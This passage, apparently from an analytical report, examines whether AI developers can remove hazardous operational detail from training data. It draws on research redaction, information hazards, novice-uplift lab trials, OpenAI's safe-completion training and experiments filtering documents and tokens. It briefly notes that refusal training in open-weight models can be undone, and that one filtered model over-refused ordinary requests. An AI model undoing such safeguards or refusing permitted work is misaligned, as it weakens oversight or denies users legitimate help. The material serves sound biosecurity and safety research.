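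*Study*, a June 2015 CIDRAP News report, describes the full experiments. The licensed antitoxin worked in mice and in nerve cell cultures, although the researchers still wanted tests with purified toxin to establish the risks. Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that the California team had got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin. If so, another laboratory could have discovered the problem fairly quickly. The redaction kept the sequence from possible attackers, but it also delayed the tests that would have shown the danger was smaller than feared.

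Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, defended redaction in a commentary on the new findings. He thought the journal had warned people of the danger while withholding what an attacker would need. But he objected to withholding the sequence from other researchers, who eventually had to determine it again from the bacterium. He argued that the team could have shared it under confidentiality agreements. He suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the agreements include a release date, to prevent scientists from using secrecy against their competitors.

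### Managed access for a 2025 paper

Managed access means giving sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, was published under this arrangement in *Science* in October 2025. The article is public, but Wittmann's group placed sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Researchers apply to the organisation, which carries out the checks. It sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is, and approved applicants must sign an agreement on its use.

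This resembles Keim's suggestion of a neutral third party. It settles in advance who decides on access and how applicants qualify, two matters the Geneva group could not settle in 2012. A rival researcher can also apply without persuading the authors. However, any approved reader could still leak the material, deliberately or by accident. The arrangement also needs staff and money for as long as the material remains sensitive. It is manageable for the data behind one paper, but it would be much harder to run for every hazardous detail in a large collection of documents.

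### Who could fill the gap

The value of a redaction also depends on the skill of the people it is meant to stop. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly capable, they probably already know an easily discovered detail or will find it themselves, so defenders may as well have it too. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, withholding even an easily discovered detail can hinder many of them. The Geneva group's point that a knowledgeable scientist could fill the gaps is therefore a weaker objection to a redaction meant to stop novices, but it becomes stronger if a novice can ask a model with an expert's knowledge to fill them.

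Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most. The bird flu dispute began after the experiments were finished and specialists had heard about them. Smyth's editors, by contrast, made their cuts before publication and did not mark where. An editor of training text can do the same, and has reason to, because a visible gap shows readers where to look.

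A journal can withhold a detail before the public sees it, but much of the text in a pretraining corpus is already public. Editing that text can't hide a published detail from people. It might still keep the detail out of a model if the editor also finds the other copies in the corpus, so success depends more on how many documents contain the detail than on how many people know it.

The editor also has to recognise which details are dangerous, and the bird flu case suggests this can be difficult even for experts with plenty of time. The NSABB's 18 voting members read the same revised paper, questioned its author and heard the same briefings, but still disagreed about whether it would help someone make a dangerous virus.

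## Where a concept ends and operational detail begins

An editor of training text would have to answer the kind of question that split the NSABB, but for millions of documents and mostly without experts to ask. The proposal's first premise is that the editor can separate the dangerous part of a text from the concept it serves. That is easy when the dangerous part is a web address, but sometimes the concept itself is the dangerous part, and some texts never contained what an attacker needs.

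### When the idea is the dangerous part

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes two ways true information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from particular details, such as a deadly germ's gene sequence or the full design of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. One of his examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs to figure out the details.

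Defanging suits data hazards. Arnon's laboratory, for example, could announce a new toxin and withhold its gene sequence. An editor can't defang an idea hazard, because the concept that the edit preserves is what creates the risk, so the idea must either stay in or come out completely. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it, and Smyth thought much the same about Hiroshima.

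Drawing attention to an idea can do harm even when the idea is already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard and points out that the more effectively defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. An editor could strip every operational detail from an assessment of a country's weakest points and still leave a ranked list of targets. Suppression can backfire in the same way. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes how the US government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses.

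Bostrom's distinction shows that the first premise can fail, but he catalogued these risks without estimating how common each one is. The premise probably fails less often in computer security, where textbooks have covered the general ideas behind most attacks for decades, than in fields where few people have had the dangerous idea yet.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but nobody learns to do it from written instructions.

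Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of a fission bomb and could calculate roughly how powerful it would be. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a friend that building one would be easy once the material was available. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but many practical tasks also proved much harder than the physicists had expected.

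MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the most modern computer models left out major pieces of physics, so they needed nuclear tests to check the models and their own judgement. The spread of the weapons fits this account. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to copy an American design, but MacKenzie finds that their histories look more like reinvention than copying.

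The two sociologists consider this evidence strong but not conclusive. A country starting now would know roughly how hard the task is and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. They also can't rule out simpler routes to a crude but working bomb.

Editing a text can't remove know-how that the text never contained. Such gaps partly help the proposal, because they may already make a published procedure too incomplete for a beginner to follow. But that protection lasts only while beginners can't get the know-how elsewhere. Some of it, like how to balance on a bicycle, may be impossible to put into words. The rest is unwritten or scattered across forum posts and troubleshooting notes, and a language model might be able to collect it and explain it to a beginner.

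### Novices with models in the laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) supports the view that models can do this. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that every leading model it tested beat human experts at answering questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who got 44%. In another study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, and those using a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one of those using only the internet. The institute also reports, without figures, that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

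Carrying out a protocol takes much more than writing a good one. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had an AI model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. The totals after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports three successes in the internet group but describes only two. In preparatory sessions, a version of the model that could see and hear often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

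*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

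The models may still have helped a little. The group with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial probably would not have detected a doubling of the odds.

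The results for growing cells weaken the case that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. People usually learn this skill from a mentor, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some know-how that is hard to write down may be easy to film, and someone editing only text would miss it.

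*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one of the other tasks, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and assemble them. In the group with models, 56 people had apparently requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. However, the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and that only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. This figure may overstate the novices' skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at hands-on work.

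Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and the models frequently gave wrong advice about it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. However, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests reasoning about laboratory procedures, found newer models comparatively poor at tasks that require tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. The 2025 trial is good evidence that the models of that time didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that missing know-how will keep an incomplete text safe, because bad information was part of what held the novices back.

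### Levels of description in computer security

Security analysts already describe attacks at different levels of detail. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that make software vulnerable. One entry, on programs that write data outside the memory reserved for them, explains the mistake and how to prevent it. A programmer doesn't need to know about any particular attack to use it. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue groups attackers' techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and gives advice on detection and examples of groups that have used each technique. Defenders use both catalogues routinely, so concept-level descriptions of attacks are clearly useful.

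These levels aren't neatly ordered from safe to dangerous. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco proposed a "pyramid of pain", which ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can recognise and block them. File hashes are at the bottom, followed by IP addresses and domain names, all of which an attacker can replace easily. Above them are the traces that an attack leaves on computers and networks, and then the attacker's tools. At the top is the attacker's way of working, which takes the most effort to change.

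The most specific data, such as file hashes, are the easiest to cut, but a hash doesn't help anyone build the file it came from. Descriptions of attackers' behaviour are the most valuable to defenders, but they can also teach a would-be attacker a lot. An editor who removed only the most specific items would mostly remove things that no attacker needs.

A better test is to ask who needs each piece of information and what it gives away. Suppose an imaginary program for viewing documents has a flaw. Analysts could describe it at five levels:

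| Level | Who needs it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weakness | Programmers and their teachers | Very little, since many programs have had the same type |
| Affected product and versions | Administrators deciding what to update | Where to look, and whose computers may be exposed |
| Description of the flaw | Developers of the fix and of similar programs; people writing detection rules | Which part of the program to study |
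| Triggering input, such as a file that crashes the viewer | Testers checking that the fix works | Proof that the flaw is real, and a starting point for an exploit |
| Working exploit | Penetration testers; researchers showing a doubtful company how serious the flaw is | A way in for anyone able to run it |

The working exploit is the obvious thing to remove, and most defenders could do without it. Administrators need the second level most urgently, although attackers can also use it to decide where to attack. The triggering input is harder to classify, because a file that merely crashes a program does little damage by itself, but a specialist could learn a lot from it.

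Researchers sometimes make an exploit safer by giving it a harmless payload, such as one that only opens the calculator. This protects a colleague who runs it by accident, much as the brackets in a defanged link protect someone who clicks on it. It does little to stop an attacker, because the method of getting in is still there.

The last level also shows why the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker safeguard in software than in biology. A ready-made exploit takes little skill to run, but a laboratory protocol still takes skill to carry out.

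### A patch, a detection rule and a laboratory tip

A security patch changes a program's code to remove a flaw. It contains no attack, and everyone who uses the program should install it. But when the code is public, a skilled reader can compare the old and new versions, and the changes may show what was wrong. The patch then reveals roughly as much as a description of the flaw.

A security patch contains nothing sensible to cut, because the corrected code is what a model that writes software should learn. An editor could remove the programmers' note explaining that the change fixes a security problem. That might keep a novice from noticing the flaw, but it wouldn't stop a specialist, and the model would no longer learn why the programmers changed the code.

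Detection rules cause a different problem. Security programs use these rules to recognize attacks, and the rules often quote part of an attack. An odd file name chosen by the attackers gives away almost nothing, but a quotation from the input that triggers a flaw may contain the most informative part of that input. The rule only works if the quotation is exact, so an editor can't put brackets in it as Grimminck does with links. A model trained on rules with the quotations removed could explain a rule's purpose, but it would have fewer examples of how to write a working rule.

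Laboratory troubleshooting tips can supply know-how that a written protocol leaves out, even though they may not look dangerous. Advice on why cells keep dying, for example, is as useful to someone making a vaccine as to someone making a weapon, and it need not mention either. OpenAI tests its models with troubleshooting questions it developed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), only people who have tried a protocol themselves should know the answers. All the models it compares scored above 63%, the score of an expert with a PhD at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

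Those questions are multiple-choice, so some of the score may come from guessing. Still, if models can answer them, much of this supposedly tacit knowledge is either in their training text or can be inferred from it. An editor looking for dangerous subjects would miss most of the sources of this knowledge, but cutting every useful laboratory tip would ruin the corpus for biologists.

### How OpenAI draws the line in answers

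Developers face a similar choice whenever a model answers a question. Anthropic, for instance, has rules on which cyber requests its models may help with. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of drawing the line inside an answer, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how it trained GPT-5 to leave out dangerous detail instead of refusing whole requests.

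Earlier OpenAI models were trained to judge the request and then comply or refuse. The researchers asked one of them, o3, for the same electrical specifications for igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, in two wordings. It answered the more technical wording in full and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5, given the technical wording, withheld the specifications and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. It also offered a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers, which is very close to defanging. A licensed professional with the data sheet could fill in the values.

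The new training teaches a model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully. When a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives high-level guidance without operational detail, a response OpenAI calls a safe-completion. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, explains why and suggests alternatives. It also refuses users who state a clear intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

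OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not targeted instructions. It applies to troubleshooting and help with generating ideas, as well as to procedures and sensitive data. It therefore covers both the laboratory tip and Bostrom's idea hazard, which an editor searching only for specific data would miss.

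In the later stage of training, each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together:

$$r = h \times s$$

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is, while a borderline violation loses only part of its reward. OpenAI thus treats safety as a matter of degree during training, even though it later sorts answers into safe and unsafe for evaluation.

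Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety information scores 2, so much of that gain could come from more informative refusals. Safety got slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, which the researchers think reflects less serious failures.

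The released models differed more. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but it was also newer and more capable, so the training method can't explain the whole difference. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on those prompts, the new method was no safer than refusal training but scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

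Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic grading. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time, and rated the two as tied in the remaining cases.

These results show that a model can learn to leave detail out and that people often prefer its answers to a refusal. It's still unclear whether OpenAI drew the line between concept and operational detail in the right place, because nobody tested whether a reader could carry out the harmful act with the help of a "safe" answer. Some later researchers want a firmer boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without replacing them with answers.

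OpenAI's task is also easier than editing training text. The model can use the full request, including any stated intention, and give different people different answers. Any detail it leaves out of an answer is still in the model. An editor of a pretraining corpus has to make one decision that applies to every future user, and removing too much or too little is hard to reverse.

### A line that depends on the reader

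The line between a concept and operational detail is sharp for a few kinds of item, such as a web address, a password or a gene sequence that nobody could guess. For most other technical text, the difference is a matter of degree and depends on what the reader already knows. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask good follow-up questions, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A description that is only background for a student could give one of these experts the last piece of information they need.

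As with redacted research, an editor therefore has to decide whom the cuts are meant to stop, and even a novice may have a model's help. Models are becoming more capable in computer security too. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. A novice with such a model may find it much easier to turn the description of a flaw into a working exploit than a novice working alone would.

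The first premise is therefore only partly true. An editor can usually remove a finished exploit and keep the explanation, but no single level of detail is safe for every reader and subject. A classifier that labels training text still has to reduce a continuous range of detail to a yes or no, and whoever sets its cut-off has to guess how capable the trained model will be.

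## Removing hazardous documents or words before training

The simplest way to keep dangerous detail out of a model is to delete the text that contains it. A developer who is unsure about a passage can cut more than necessary, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding exactly what to remove. The proposal's second premise is that developers can do this across a whole training corpus without ruining the rest. Document filtering removes whole documents. Token filtering keeps the documents but hides or ignores chosen words inside them, which is closer to defanging. Experiments show that both can remove most of a model's knowledge of a subject with little effect on other subjects. It is much less clear that either can remove the working details of a subject while preserving an understanding of it.

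### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran the most detailed public test of document filtering. They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats, and compared the models' knowledge.

Their filter has two stages, and the first is a list of keywords. To build it, the researchers had a language model pull technical terms out of 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training text, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.

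A classifier, a small language model trained to sort text, reads the rest. Nearly all the examples that experts had labelled were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in many other kinds of text. So the researchers had a model rewrite some papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that another model had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one slightly suspicious chunk is enough to remove it.

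On test documents, the keyword list found 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly", so an ordinary article on public health could easily contain two of them. The hazardous share of flagged documents was probably lower in the real corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keywords alone would have removed.

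The researchers' strong filter used only the keyword list. It removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a final phase of training on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific text. The weak filter also used only keywords in pretraining but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The share of text removed could be higher than the share of documents, since a long scientific paper is more likely than a short web page to contain two of the terms.

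Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in total. The filtered models went through some of their remaining text a second time to reach the same amount. In the closed-book tests, they scored as follows:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options not shown together | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
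| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The two biology columns use the harder versions of the WMDP questions, on which chance is still 25%. The filtered models scored at about chance when they could not compare the answers side by side, but on the multiple-choice version they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead could be test-taking skill that the harder version did not eliminate, and some could be real knowledge from general biology or from documents that the filter missed.

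A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two percentage points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed the same, which suggests that the filtered model did know less.

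The general tests cover school and professional subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday situations. Two of the three filtered models averaged slightly higher than the unfiltered one, but this doesn't mean that filtering made them more capable. Most of the weak filter's gain comes from the reading test, which is volatile, since its scores also rose by eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training. On the test of school and professional subjects, the weak filter made almost no difference (44.8%, against 44.9% without filtering), while the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points.

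Building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. The difference in machine time was smaller. The filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. This is still a modest amount of computation, because a developer can reuse a filtered corpus for many models. Filtering should also take a smaller share of the total for larger models, since the computation it needs depends on the amount of text, while training computation also grows with model size.

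Filtering wasn't clearly better than safeguards added after training in these closed-book tests. Methods that scramble a finished model's handling of hazardous text did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the others. The case for filtering rests more on its durability when someone trains the model further, discussed under the fourth premise.

Anthropic's experiment, by Chen and colleagues, aimed at a narrower target: harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team fine-tuned a small language model on examples of harmful and harmless text, used it to score every document, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the original. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction,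 because it measures the loss against the unfiltered model's lead over chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The filtered model showed no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, or on questions about ordinary chemistry and biology. The chemistry and biology results are encouraging because a filter that removes too much would do the most damage there. But the unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The result doesn't show how well the same filter would work on a model with more of that knowledge.

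### Filtering words inside documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A long article on farming may contain one paragraph about disease, so a filter must either discard the whole article or let the paragraph through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine, which small models can learn to some extent, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

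The first step was to label the medical words in a sample of text. The pair used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature might respond to general health information and another to research on a particular drug. They had a second model read descriptions of the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. They labelled a token as medical only if it strongly activated at least two of these features, because some also responded to neighbouring subjects such as biochemistry.

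The next step extended the labels to whole phrases. The program labeled a token medical if it sat beside a medical token and activated any medical feature, and repeated this until no labels changed. A filter should remove all three words of "insert the catheter", because removing only "catheter" would leave the surrounding instruction in place. Short passages can also teach a model more than one might expect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English training documents because a few of them quoted French phrases.

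Running the sparse autoencoder over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the pair used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. This classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Its labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

The last step is to train a model on the labelled text, for which they tried two methods. In loss masking, the model still sees the medical words, but the training program never rewards it for predicting them. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Loss masking changes this to

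$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual token $x_t$ given the earlier tokens. The multiplier $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, so medical tokens drop out of the sum. The second method, removal, leaves the same tokens out of the sum and also replaces each one with a marker for hidden text, so they are never part of the model's input. Masking keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something from medical words when they help it predict the words around them. Removal prevents this but leaves holes in the text.

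The labels confirmed that whole documents are a poor unit for filtering medical text. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier trained on similar data flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Discarding them would therefore remove as much non-medical text as medical text, and would leave the medical passages in the other documents.

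### What the filtered models no longer knew

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Using 521-million-parameter models, they compared token filtering with document filtering while removing between 3% and 50% of the text. When both methods made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering harmed their ability to predict biology papers less.

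They expressed the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown, which is the compute spent on the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models.

The exact multiple is less certain than the difference between the methods. For models trained in this way, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main experiments, so the figure may depend on extending a trend line past the measured points. The measure also favours token filtering somewhat, because the filter directly affects how models predict medical words, so the pair also tested their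 largest models with questions.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. The token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on biology, the main sign of damage to a subject the researchers wanted to keep. Their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects held up.

The models also answered common health questions, and another model graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers far less accurate, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main text reports a 10-fold fall in correctness and a 4-fold fall in relevance and coherence. The caption of the chart of these results reports a fall of up to 20-fold in correctness and a 3-fold fall in the other two. The larger figure for correctness may come from the more effective of the two token methods, but that would not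 explain why the other figures also differ.

The published answers show how much understanding the filtering removed. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model still connected botulism with food but gave the wrong causes. The model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described a problem of cell division. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models explained a cold in terms of low temperatures.

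### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might be hard to control when asked about it. It could make up an answer or fail to recognise that it should refuse. Earlier studies of toxic language found that models trained on less of it could be worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

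The pair suggest that the model trained with removal had an easier task, because it only had to separate words it had learned to use from words it had not. To recognise toxic language, by contrast, a model has to judge context, because it knows the individual words from other settings. A follow-up test fits this explanation. They checked whether a simple classifier could use the internal activity of 61-million-parameter models to tell texts about neurology from texts about infectious disease. With the token-filtered models, the classifier separated medicine from everything else about as well as it did with the others, but it was much worse at telling the two fields apart.

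This is a serious weakness for defanging, because a safe assistant needs to explain how people catch an infectious disease but refuse to help anyone spread it. A model that recognises only that a question concerns unfamiliar medicine has little basis for treating the two requests differently. The follow-up used only the smallest models, so larger ones may do better. Small token-filtered models were also slightly worse at distinguishing medical text from other text, and that gap closed as the models grew.

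### When the labels are wrong

Any automatic filter makes mistakes. To test their effect, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and retrained the models. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when few labels were wrong, but mattered less when many already were. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text. This worked reasonably well for larger models, which could learn the other subjects from what remained, but they still lost some performance.

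Filtering was also about ten times less effective when the pair started it 40% of the way through training. A developer who discovers a hazardous category halfway through a training run therefore can't expect to get most of the benefit by filtering the remaining data.

It is also hard to tell in advance which classifier will work best. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a model write harmful and harmless ones and used these to compare all but one of their classification methods. A large model given written instructions about what counted as harmful scored best. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents that the small classifier had flagged. But models trained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect this happened because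 real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, and because harm is hard to define in instructions. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text and testing it on the harmful questions.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to make labelling mistakes matter less. They keep the hazardous text in the training data but steer what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters, which they delete after training by setting them to zero. When a document clearly belongs to the unwanted subject, the training program updates only these parameters. When a document clearly belongs elsewhere, the program switches them off, so the model learns to work without them. Documents with no clear label go through ordinary training.

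An unlabelled document about the unwanted subject does less harm with this method than with filtering. The reserved parameters already handle much of that subject, so they also absorb most of what the model learns from the stray document. To test this, the team trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. When they deliberately left some Spanish unlabelled, ordinary filtering quickly lost its effect, while their method declined more slowly. However, their method damaged the models' English somewhat more than filtering did.

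The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, their model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, though it took about 6% more compute to reach that level. A developer could also use the method to produce two versions of a model, one that keeps the reserved parameters, for people with managed access, and one without them, for everyone else.

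Shilov and colleagues found that less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other parameters as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Like the document and token filters, their method targets whole subjects, so using it for defanging would still require someone to label the operational details.

### What developers say about their own filters

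AI companies have published much less about the filters they use in practice. O'Brien and colleagues list public statements from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2025 that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters resemble those in the published experiments or work as well.

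Chen and colleagues' study is more informative because it compares several filters and reports failures, but it is an experiment and does not describe the filter used for any released model. The developers of some specialised biology models have at least named the material they left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the large group of organisms that includes humans. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Such categories are easier to apply than a definition of harmful prose because sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

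The company Reflection released Beam, a general-purpose open-weight model, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens. The report leaves filters for specific harms to future work. To discourage dangerous answers, Reflection relied mainly on training the model to refuse, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to undo that training.

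Reflection's filter also redacted some material inside documents, which shows that editing text at this scale is practical for at least some kinds of content. But personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses are among the easiest details to find and remove, as are the web addresses that analysts defang.

### Removing a subject and removing its details

O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology from their models, and Rathi and Radford removed medicine. Neither study tried to remove the working details of a subject while keeping the explanations. The keyword filter discarded background material along with anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to define the limits of acceptable dual-use knowledge, and used WMDP as their target.

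The token filter made more precise cuts, but it targeted just as broad a category. A model that attributes botulism to social media has lost the concept as well as the detail. It is hard to misuse for medical purposes, but it can't help a doctor, and a security model with similar gaps couldn't help a defender. Chen and colleagues came closest to separating harmful text from related harmless text, but they removed whole documents, including any useful explanations, and their harmless questions tested general chemistry and biology rather than an understanding of the hazards.

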